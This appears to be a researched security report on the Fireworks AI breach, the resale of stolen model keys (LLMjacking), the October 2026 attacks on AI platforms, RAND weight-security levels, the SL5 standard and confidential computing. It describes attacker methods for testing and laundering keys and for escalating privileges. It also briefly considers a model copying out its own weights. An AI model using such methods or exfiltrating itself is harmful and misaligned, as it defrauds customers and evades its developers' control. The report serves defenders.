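After the breach, Fireworks temporarily switched off the tools that let customers upload and download datasets for batch inference and training. It also replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened access to stored data. The Training SDK stayed available without retention, so customers could still run some kinds of training.

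### What Fireworks has not explained

Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder got its internal credentials before 6 October. Customers cannot tell whether an employee fell for a phishing message, a key leaked in public code or a supplier lost one, so it is hard for them to judge whether the repairs fixed the cause.

It is also unclear whether one intrusion caused the losses at all three customers. David notes that each company points to Fireworks but that no public statement confirms a single cause. The misuse of internal credentials is the only event in the public timeline that could explain the theft of Uber's data on 7 October. Notion heard from Fireworks nine days after the break-in through the outside cloud company, so its transcripts may have come from the development machines. Cursor has not said publicly when the attacker copied its traces. It could have lost the key in either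 break-in, though the tampered extension appeared only five days after the later one.

Fireworks links the attacks to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim and attributes it only to Fireworks. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks had evidence tying a criminal group to the early-October breach but did not identify who was behind the one on 24 October. Two groups could have been involved, or one group could have sold what it found to another. Placing malware in a code editor is unusual for someone who only wants to resell access to models, though developers' computers often hold keys to such models.

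### The first lawsuit

Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, sued Fireworks in a federal court in California on 17 November. Komorski had uploaded a driver's licence when signing up with Uber, and accuses Fireworks of failing to protect such data properly. Uber is not a defendant. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint includes claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and violation of an Illinois law that limits what businesses may do with information from a driver's licence. Successful plaintiffs under that law can recover at least $250 for each violation.

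Komorski wants to represent everyone in the United States whose licence data the intruder reached, and asks for damages and an order that Fireworks improve its security. The lawsuit's claims are so far only allegations, and Komorski can represent the other drivers only if the court certifies them as a class. Several state attorneys general have received Uber's notices, but no regulator is publicly known to have taken action against Fireworks over the breach. If the lawsuit goes ahead, Fireworks may have to hand over internal records that show how it lost the credentials.

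## Stolen cloud credentials and the resale of model access

Fireworks attributes its breach to a group that sells stolen access to language models. With a customer's stolen key, such a group can send requests to a model and sell the answers, and the customer gets the bill. This is called LLMjacking. It doesn't require the customer's weights or training data, and the provider's access check doesn't stop it because the key is valid.

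### From 2024 to an organised trade

*LLMjacking*, published by the security company Sysdig in May 2024, gave the practice its name. The intruders Sysdig observed had stolen cloud credentials through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, according to the AI Incident Database. They used a script that could check credentials against ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI. Sysdig also found a reverse proxy, a server that passes on other people's requests, which suggested they were selling access. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day.

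At first the intruders used only models that the victim had already enabled. CyberInsider reported that later that year they began enabling models themselves. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on 11 July 2024. That November, Wiz, a cloud security company now part of Google, identified one intruder using stolen keys in several AWS environments (*New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity*).

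By early 2026, separate groups were searching for exposed AI systems, testing them and selling the access. Techzine reported that Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on honeypots (decoy systems that log what intruders do) between December 2025 and January 2026. Honeypots have no real customers, so the number measures attempts, not successful thefts.

### How keys leak

Many keys come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and keys from infected computers. Criminals can rent one for a few hundred dollars a month. Some victims are developers who install what looks like a game file on a personal computer. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that AWS credentials made up 46% of the secrets in Wiz's data and Google Cloud credentials 13%. Keys for AI platforms made up about 5%, which understates the risk to models because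 an AWS or Google Cloud credential may also give access to that provider's models.

Infostealers also take session tokens, which a website issues after someone logs in. A thief who loads one into their own browser can skip multifactor authentication, the extra check at login.

Other keys are in public code. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* mentions a Reddit user who normally spent $180 a month and claimed that a stolen key had cost them $82,314 in two days. The claim is unconfirmed. A key restricted to the services it was meant for could not have run up charges on a model.

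Unit 42 reports that attackers also steal credentials with self-spreading malware, which they publish in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installs an infected package, the malware steals the credentials on that machine and infects the packages the developer later releases.

### Testing and reselling a key

Thieves with thousands of keys first have to find out which ones work. Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, which are short pieces of text unrelated to access tokens. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that thieves limit the model's answer to one token, so the test costs almost nothing and causes no visible jump in use. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that on Bedrock they also check whether the customer has turned on logging of model calls, and start using the models if it is off.

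Working keys then go to a reseller, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer" and Unit 42 a "transfer station". A customer sends a prompt to the reseller's server, which picks a key from its pool, forwards the prompt to the real provider and returns the answer. If a victim revokes one key, the server can switch to another. Many resellers run the same few open-source programs, which also handle billing.

Buyers want lower prices or models unavailable in their country, and some are developers who may not know the access is stolen. The reseller can read buyers' prompts or give them a weaker model than they paid for.

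One reseller, Jet Night, offered "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month. Google estimated that Jet Night cost one victim almost $1 million. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so the thieves may have gained far less than the victim lost.

Some cheap model access does not depend on stolen keys. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a service that claims to pool the free credits AI companies give to start-ups. Its operators can obtain these credits by using bots to register fake accounts. Another service, Poison Claude, accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

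### What Google and Mandiant found

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Intruders most often got in with a stolen or exposed cloud credential, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Some intruders used an employee's credentials to create new access keys, which worked without multifactor authentication.

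A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a web page that posed as an application form to join a group of model users. It used the page to send people to the real model service and ask them to copy back a block of text that contained their access token.

Some intruders then exploited the right to create tokens for other service accounts. An administrator may give an account this right so that it can briefly act as another. An intruder who controls the weaker account can request a token for the stronger one without stealing its key. In Mandiant's cases, intruders used such tokens to copy database passwords and other companies' keys from the victim's store of secrets. The Custom Code Service Agent on Google's AI platform has the same kind of right, but XM Cyber's researchers could not use it because their token's scope was too narrow.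 Customers can reduce the risk by granting the right over one named account instead of a whole project.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never used their cloud provider's language models until an intruder switched them on. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident. Activation is a useful warning sign because it comes before the large charges. One attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to avoid controls, and watched the billing page to see how much the victim was losing.

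In some cases Mandiant handled, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million in total. In one incident, the intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. These cases were serious enough for the victims to call in Mandiant, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical theft. Unit 42 has also handled cases with losses of nearly $1 million, in which a reseller was using an exposed credential within minutes.

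Muncaster (2026) reports in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Google expects criminals to start to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking, the use of stolen computing power to create cryptocurrency. Cryptojacking usually builds up slowly, whereas a stolen model key can produce a large bill within hours.

### One stolen key over five days

In Case A of *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, written for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) trace a stolen AWS key. The key belonged to a business customer of an unnamed vendor that had been breached, and most of the key's earlier traffic had come from the vendor's machines. The last column of the table lists signals the customer could have looked for.

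| When | What the intruders did | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft at the vendor | Asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, then used Claude Opus 5.5 | The vendor's key in use from a home internet address |
| The next four days | Made 14 to 120 calls a day to check that the key still worked | An unfamiliar program calling from outside the vendor |
| Day four | Called each available model once, through dozens of addresses | Requests for models the customer did not use |
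| A few hours later | Looked up the account's limits for Bedrock and for rented machines | A key meant for running models asking about limits |
| 22 seconds after that | Began calling models in bulk | A sudden rise in calls |
| Within the next half hour | Made over 1,000 calls in under a minute to compare limits and models across regions | Requests about regions the customer did not use |
| Thirty hours in all | Made about 800,000 calls, until someone dealt with the stolen key | Very high use, and eventually a large bill |

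The first test was part of a one-minute sweep that tried keys from several organisations. Wiz also tracked one of the other keys. The daily checks on the two keys ran about a minute apart, which suggests a single automated job.

The source of the calls was a much better clue to the theft than their number. The vendor had used the key heavily, so a few dozen extra calls in the first four days would not have stood out from its normal traffic. A rule that accepted the key only from the vendor's network, like the one Cursor introduced after its breach, would have blocked the first test.

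About 90% of the bulk calls succeeded, partly because the customer's policy for the key allowed global inference profiles. AWS divides its data centres into regions and limits how fast a customer can call a model. A cross-region inference profile gives customers more capacity by letting AWS send a request to another region with room for it, and a global profile can use regions around the world. The intruders sent every call through a global profile, so AWS turned away only about 6% of the calls for exceeding a limit. About three quarters of the successful calls went to Anthropic's Opus models.

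If the policy had allowed only the models and regions the vendor needed, AWS would probably have refused many more calls. The intruders could still have used the permitted models up to the regional limit. Customers who need global profiles should monitor total use across all regions, because an alarm for one region may miss most of the traffic.

### Why spending alerts are late

Many AI providers do not limit customers' usage. They bill for tokens at regular intervals, so a victim may learn of a theft only after the thief has used a great many. In Case A, a spending alert would have had almost nothing to detect for four days.

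Suppose the insurer usually spends $6,000 a month on models and sets an alert at $10,000. Halfway through the month, a thief starts running up charges of $100,000 a day, or about $4,200 an hour. Spending passes the alert level in under two hours. If the billing data take eight hours to arrive, and nobody reads the warning for another eight because it comes at night, the loss is about $75,000 by the time someone reads it.

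An alert on the number of calls per hour, or on an unusual change in it, would come sooner. But an intruder with an administrator's account may be able to switch it off. Unit 42 has found that attackers use stolen developer accounts to remove billing limits and disable alerts and logs. The identities that run models should therefore not have permission to change these settings, and any change should trigger a separate alert.

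A quota works without anyone watching, because the provider refuses requests above a set number. It also lets a customer calculate the most that a thief could spend in an hour. Google recommends quotas for each model as well as overall spending caps. The intruders in Case A tried every model they could find, so small quotas on twenty models may add up to a large loss. Blocking unused models is safer.

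A tight quota can also let a thief cause an outage. If the insurer's claims software shares a quota with the stolen key, the thief can use up the quota and stop the software from working. A separate limit for each key avoids this. Some customers will still choose a high limit because an interruption would cost them more than a day of fraud, so they depend more on noticing a thief's first test of a stolen key.

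Unit 42 says victims have little hope of recovering the money from the AI provider and warns that a large enough bill could bankrupt a small company.

### The October 2026 campaign

The key in Case A came from one of a series of breaches at companies that host or run software for AI developers. Read and McCarthy listed nine such companies, including Fireworks, that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and added three more in early November. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies disclosed twenty related incidents between the list's first appearance and 23 November, which may include those at the three companies added later.

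The companies have disclosed different causes, and some have disclosed none.

| Company | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Misuse of internal credentials |
| Zeabur | Leaked internal credentials |
| Lightning AI | Access to credentials |
| Railway | A previously unknown flaw in its build systems |
| Warp | An outside vendor |
| OpenCode | An old system |
| Andromeda, CommandCode, Northflank | None in Wiz's account |

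Zeabur, which runs customers' applications and is now closing down, has published the fullest explanation. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that the intruder read about 3.2 million environment variables, the settings in which customers often keep their keys, from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company had not changed them since January 2024. It had replaced credentials after a breach in August but missed these tokens.

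Railway, which also hosts applications, encrypted its customers' environment variables, but the intruder may have obtained some of them in decrypted form. A hosting platform has to decrypt these variables to start a customer's program, so an intruder who controls the part of the platform that does this can get them too. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* attributes the theft to the flaw in Railway's build systems. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports that the $740,000 is Railway's figure for fraudulent AI charges made with its customers' stolen keys.

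The list is probably incomplete. Heaton also describes a theft at TiDB Cloud, a database service. An intruder used a stolen service identity to copy the company's internal data, including customers' encrypted API keys, over about four weeks from early September to early October.

### Was one group responsible?

Several of the companies believe the attacks are connected. Railway thinks it was one of a series of platforms attacked for their customers' AI keys, and Andromeda called its breach part of an "industry-wide attack". Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents. In every public account, the intruders looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

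This is good evidence that the breaches had a common aim, but weak evidence that one attacker carried them out. Wiz found no single flaw or supplier linking the breaches. Unconnected thieves would choose the same targets if resellers pay well for model keys. They may also use the same tools, such as ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to carry out break-ins. ARTEX has hundreds of modified versions, and McCarthy and Ramati warn that unrelated attackers use it.

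The companies also disagree about the motive. Fireworks blames criminals who want money, as Greig reports, but OpenCode and CommandCode think the intruders wanted to train another model on the answers. Both could be true if the thieves sold access to someone who was training a model.

Wiz has better evidence linking a separate set of attacks to one operator. Between late October and mid-November, the attacker tried stolen credentials, public sign-up pages and open storage at more than a dozen organisations. The attacker's software labelled its work "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorised break-in) and numbered its tasks in a sequence that continued from one victim to the next. It also used an unusual version of Amazon's Python library. These traces were more useful than network addresses for linking the attacks, because the operator used more than 220 addresses against a single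 target. Wiz is more confident of the link for some victims than for others.

At one victim, this operator used stolen credentials to get into private code repositories. The victim's cloud trusted its automated build system, so the operator added branches of code that made the build system expose its secrets. No comparable traces linking the October breaches are public. The tests on the two keys that Wiz followed suggest that one group handled keys from several organisations, but the group could have bought them.

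### Gateways that hold many keys

A company that uses models from several providers may send all its requests through an AI gateway. The gateway stores a key for each provider, routes each request to a model and records who used which model. This keeps the providers' keys off employees' computers, and the company can give each team its own limited key. Unit 42, whose parent company sells a gateway, recommends using one. But an intruder who takes over the gateway may get every provider's key.

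Microsoft examined attacks on AI systems exposed to outsiders, including gateways that run the open-source program LiteLLM (Gund and Maniath, 2026, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*). The intruders collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. Google reported that attackers had used a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, to give themselves administrator rights.

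In October 2026, attackers used a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), they then stole GitHub tokens and published a malicious Python package, which stole credentials from people who installed it and left a backdoor. A leaked gateway key can therefore put a company's software at risk as well as its model budget.

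The gateway's own identity is privileged, and a company can protect it by keeping the gateway off the public internet, installing security updates quickly and replacing the master key regularly. Each provider key stored in the gateway should also have a spending limit set with the provider, because an intruder who controls the gateway can switch off its limits but not the provider's.

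## Security levels for model weights: the RAND framework and the SL5 standard

An owner can revoke a stolen model key but cannot recall stolen weights. A thief with one complete copy of the weights can duplicate it and run the model for as long as they have the hardware.

The weights of a leading model are also worth far more than most files of their size. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights pays only to run the model, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

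Someone who steals a model's weights can also run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that block more requests and limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, but a thief who copied the weights of either model would have both.

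A government might steal model weights. US Vice President Vance warned in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military and intelligence purposes, as Anthropic noted in a 2026 statement on open-weight models. He did not identify a particular theft of weights in that warning. By 2024, RAND knew of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral.

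### Five classes of attacker and 38 routes

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. The classes range from amateurs to the most capable states pursuing a top priority. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can.

The report lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Four categories cover digital intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, perhaps through a forgotten copy with weaker protection. The other five cover suppliers, human spies, physical entry, eavesdropping and weaknesses specific to AI. Attackers have used most of these routes against real organisations, and some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180.

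RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who helped estimate how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack route against an average technology company, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND used these scores to build its security levels, assigning each defence to the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of succeeding with the route it blocks. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but not for the strongest attackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals could leave all eight open.

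The scores for state attackers are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but not about states, whose operations rarely become public. Most experts also commented on fewer than half of the routes.

### What each level must withstand

Each security level (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
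|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor authentication, narrow permissions, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a central system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
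| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, a developer has to assume that an attacker already has some inside access or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. From SL4 up, hardware has to enforce the most important limits, because RAND no longer trusts software alone at critical points.

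Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards the main copy of the weights but leaves another copy on a researcher's laptop, a thief can get the weights by stealing the laptop.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It also described its lists of measures as a starting point, not a standard that a company can comply with. A laboratory that claims to meet a level is therefore making its own judgement, unless an outside assessor has tested it.

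### Weight enclaves and authorised software

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top level into detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes engineers from leading laboratories and data centre companies. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

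The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a laboratory whose AI is close to doing AI research without human help. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This matters because an SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, so the public could not send prompts to a model on it.

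Inside that network, the weights are kept in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines with even stricter rules. Training, fine-tuning and running a protected model all happen in an enclave, as does research on the model's internal workings. Staff and software elsewhere on the network can send requests to the model and receive answers, but cannot open the weights file.

An enclave runs only authorised software, which must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, which rules out the notebooks that data scientists use on SageMaker and Vertex AI. An enclave would also have blocked the code that Unit 42 used to obtain tokens on Vertex AI.

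Research still requires a great deal of untested code, much of it written by AI. Under the standard, this code runs in confined environments elsewhere on the network, without direct access to the weights.

Even if every program is signed, an intruder who controls the surrounding machine might run several approved operations in an order that gradually copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chip could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or that developers could combine small operations into larger fixed ones and verify those. They do not yet know whether either approach is practical for training.

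The standard also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights and forbids anyone from being alone in the secure area. Entrances have interlocking doors that stop one person from following another through. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that a model might try to copy out its own weights. They treat this as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same measures to help, but this version of the standard has no measures specifically for it.

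### How long a theft would take

Model weights are enormous and a model's answers are short, so a limit on outbound bandwidth can leave a connection fast enough for the answers but too slow to steal the weights in a practical amount of time. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it.

The time needed to steal the weights is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte.

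| Outbound limit | Time at one byte per parameter | Time at half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 58 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |

At 100 kilobytes per second, the agents that spent about two days in Hugging Face's systems could have taken less than 2% of such a model. The intruder who copied data from TiDB Cloud for about four weeks could have taken a quarter. But RAND reports that most advanced attackers remain undiscovered for years. At that speed, an intruder could take three complete copies in a year. A developer facing such attackers needs a lower limit or a good chance of noticing them within weeks. The standard leaves the limit to each developer, who has to base it on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

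A thief can steal the weights faster by compressing them. Rounding each parameter to half a byte halves the transfer time and often does little harm to the model's ability. Harsher rounding saves more time but does more damage. A thief who could run code in the enclave might also train a much smaller imitation there and steal that instead, which is another reason to allow only authorised software. The bandwidth limit barely protects small files. At 100 kilobytes per second, a thief could copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in 17 minutes, so customers' fine-tuned models need other defences.

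Splitting the file helps a thief only if the pieces leave through connections with separate limits. Ten connections at 100 kilobytes per second each could carry the whole model in under 12 days. The limit therefore has to apply to an enclave's total traffic. If a developer keeps the same model in ten enclaves, a thief who gets into all of them can take a tenth of it from each. Hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary answers may evade monitoring, but they still count towards the limit.

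A bandwidth limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. RAND's measures for the top two levels therefore include a ban on devices near the weights, rigorous inspections and supervised access for everyone.

Low bandwidth limits are much more practical inside a laboratory than in a public service. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes per second is about 25,000 tokens per second, enough to send 500 people 50 tokens per second each. Serving a million people at that rate would require 200 megabytes per second. With that much bandwidth, an attacker could extract a terabyte in less than an hour and a half. The developer could divide the users among many sites, but every site would need its own copy of the weights.

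This difference may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues propose to save bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by sending out only the final answer without the model's written reasoning.

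### Training across several sites

Each enclave has to be in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to be made on encrypted drives.

This rule is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants to train one model at several sites. During training, the machines repeatedly calculate corrections to the weights and share them, so that every site continues with the same model. A full set of corrections can be as large as the weights. If it came to 1 terabyte, a single exchange at 100 kilobytes per second would take 116 days, whereas a courier could deliver a drive within a day. Training may need many thousands of exchanges, so even a day for each is very long.

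Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. The sites would work separately and exchange corrections once a day by courier. The researchers do not know how well this would work and invite other proposals.

They also ask whether the rule is necessary. They allow long-distance links between other parts of the SL5 network if the traffic passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. If such links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, developers might be able to use them between enclaves as well. If not, a developer may have to train each of its most sensitive models at one site, which would limit the computing power it could use.

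### What laboratories claim

The SL5 Standard's lead author said in the talk *Security* that laboratories do not publicly state which level they have reached. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the standard, but that does not show that these companies meet it.

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it aims to stop. Its February 2026 risk report describes protections, called ASL-3, that are intended to prevent most attackers outside governments from stealing weights. These protections do not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

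Anthropic does not translate this into a RAND level. Its goal goes beyond SL2 but falls short of SL3, which also covers disgruntled employees who work near the weights. Some of its measures, though, are typical of higher levels. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, and doing so also forced it to find out where data was leaving its systems. Anthropic describes its models' weights as several terabytes, so the limits are more useful for them than for the model in the example.

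Other measures address the kinds of theft seen at Hugging Face and Fireworks. Anthropic rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. Employees with privileged cloud access must log in again every hour, and a second employee must approve access to weights. The gaps are harder to judge from outside, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports one, that offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

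Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy sets SL4 as the industry's goal and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic states in the policy that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if it has to do so alone.

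### Weights on other companies' clouds

Anthropic serves its main models directly and through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Customers of these platforms can send prompts but cannot download the weights. The cloud providers' machines still have to load the weights to produce answers, and an intruder will look for the least protected copy, so the model's security also depends on each provider's buildings, staff and service identities.

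Anthropic can use its partners' access controls to restrict where requests come from and where weights can be stored, but it cannot supervise everyone who enters a partner's data centre. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, if taken literally, could include cloud engineers who can request access to the machines, even if they have no permission to open the weights. Hardware isolation could reduce what these engineers can read.

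A cloud provider can offer a much more isolated service. Anthropic also runs models for the US government on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance and works from an accredited network. This would not work for a public service, whose customers connect over the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that serving customers from an SL5 system would require more research. The SL5 Standard mostly avoids this problem by focusing on internal use. A laboratory could follow it for its most capable model and still serve less sensitive models from other companies' clouds, but it could not sell the protected model through those clouds.

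### Is the highest level worth its cost?

Strict isolation slows researchers down. Someone who cannot write code on the systems that hold the weights has to submit a program, wait for tests and a signature, and repeat the process after each mistake. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to perhaps a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impossible.

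RAND answers that good interfaces make the trade-off less severe. Many people who work with a model need its outputs or measurements of its behaviour, and software can provide these without giving them access to the weights file. The SL5 Standard follows the same reasoning by putting most experiments outside the enclaves.

A laboratory may also have better uses for its security staff. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed a prototype of an extremely secure research environment to make many smaller improvements first. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. This order makes sense if ordinary weaknesses remain, because an intruder could use those instead of attacking the isolated network.

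By October, Anthropic had built the prototype and was running work in it to measure the loss of productivity, but its update gives no figures for that loss. Anthropic had not concentrated on physical security to match. It planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, so it evidently considered the idea practical for some purposes. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could reveal a tampered or substituted model but would not prevent theft.

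Competition makes the cost harder to accept, because a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful ones. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. That is a reason for common rules or public support, but it does not show that the measures are too expensive for society. The task force's approach reduces the immediate burden by letting a laboratory prepare buildings and hardware now and accept the strictest working rules only when it has a model that needs them. The preparation costs money even if the laboratory never has such a model.

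Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Either view would make SL5 a poor investment, but a defence can be worthwhile even if it only delays a theft. If rivals will match a model within a year, keeping it safe for most of that year preserves much of its value.

Few organisations need to settle this argument. A state is unlikely to spend a billion dollars trying to steal the insurer's claims model, so the insurer's money would probably be better spent on the basic measures in SL1 and SL2.

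### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. In distillation, someone sends the model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but it is a form of theft when an outsider does it to build an imitation without permission.

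Weight security does not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which the service exists to deliver. The amount of data is also small. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, which would take about 11 hours to transfer at 100 kilobytes per second.

The result is an imitation with different weights. It tends to work best on tasks like those in the collected prompts. Its maker still has to pay for training and usually needs a reasonably capable model to start from. If the original model refuses dangerous requests, its answers contain less dangerous knowledge to copy, but the original developer cannot monitor the imitation or switch it off.

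Illicit distillation is one of seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case in the report, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's Fable- or Mythos-class models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. A ban stops a distiller from collecting more answers but does not recover those already received.

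RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes. Its measures for SL3 include monitoring for malicious queries and limiting how many requests one set of credentials can make. A distiller can get around the limit by using many accounts or stolen keys. Getting around it may have been one motive for the thefts of October 2026. A strict limit would also affect legitimate customers, some of whom send millions of requests.

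A developer can make a model's answers less useful for training an imitator by withholding the step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for that training than a final answer. Customers then lose a way to check how the model reached its conclusion.

A rival may also gain a great deal from a developer's research ideas. RAND estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling computing power each year. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways such ideas can leak and proposes five security levels for protecting the ideas. A bandwidth limit offers little protection against these leaks, because an employee can reveal an important idea in a short conversation.

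## Confidential computing: keeping data and weights from the provider

Cloud providers routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic. But a processor cannot normally calculate with encrypted data, so a machine must decrypt the data and the model before running a job. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the prompts, answers and weights are then in memory as plain text. Anyone with enough control over the machine, including the provider's administrators, can read them.

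A customer-managed key, which the customer controls and the provider uses to encrypt stored data, does not change this. The insurer could revoke the key to block access to its claims bucket, but any job that uses the claims must still decrypt them.

Confidential computing addresses this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. On cloud servers, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine. The provider's hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, can start and stop it but does not have the encryption key for its memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its GPUs, the processors that run most large models.

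### One confidential request, step by step

Suppose the insurer wants to use a language model to summarise medical claims on a rented Intel server with an NVIDIA GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe the hardware's role, and *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's tools for the rest.

1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The hardware records a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the software it loads. The GPU also starts in a confidential mode.
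2. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, which a customer can trace back to the manufacturer. This is attestation. The processor's report contains the measurement.
3. The insurer, or a verification service it trusts, checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software the insurer approved.
4. If everything matches, the insurer's key service releases the keys to any encrypted files the job needs.
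5. The insurer's software opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and sends the claim through it.
6. Software in the TEE decrypts the claim and passes it to the GPU over another encrypted link. If several GPUs share the work, they also encrypt the traffic between them.
7. The model writes the summary, and the TEE encrypts it before sending it back.

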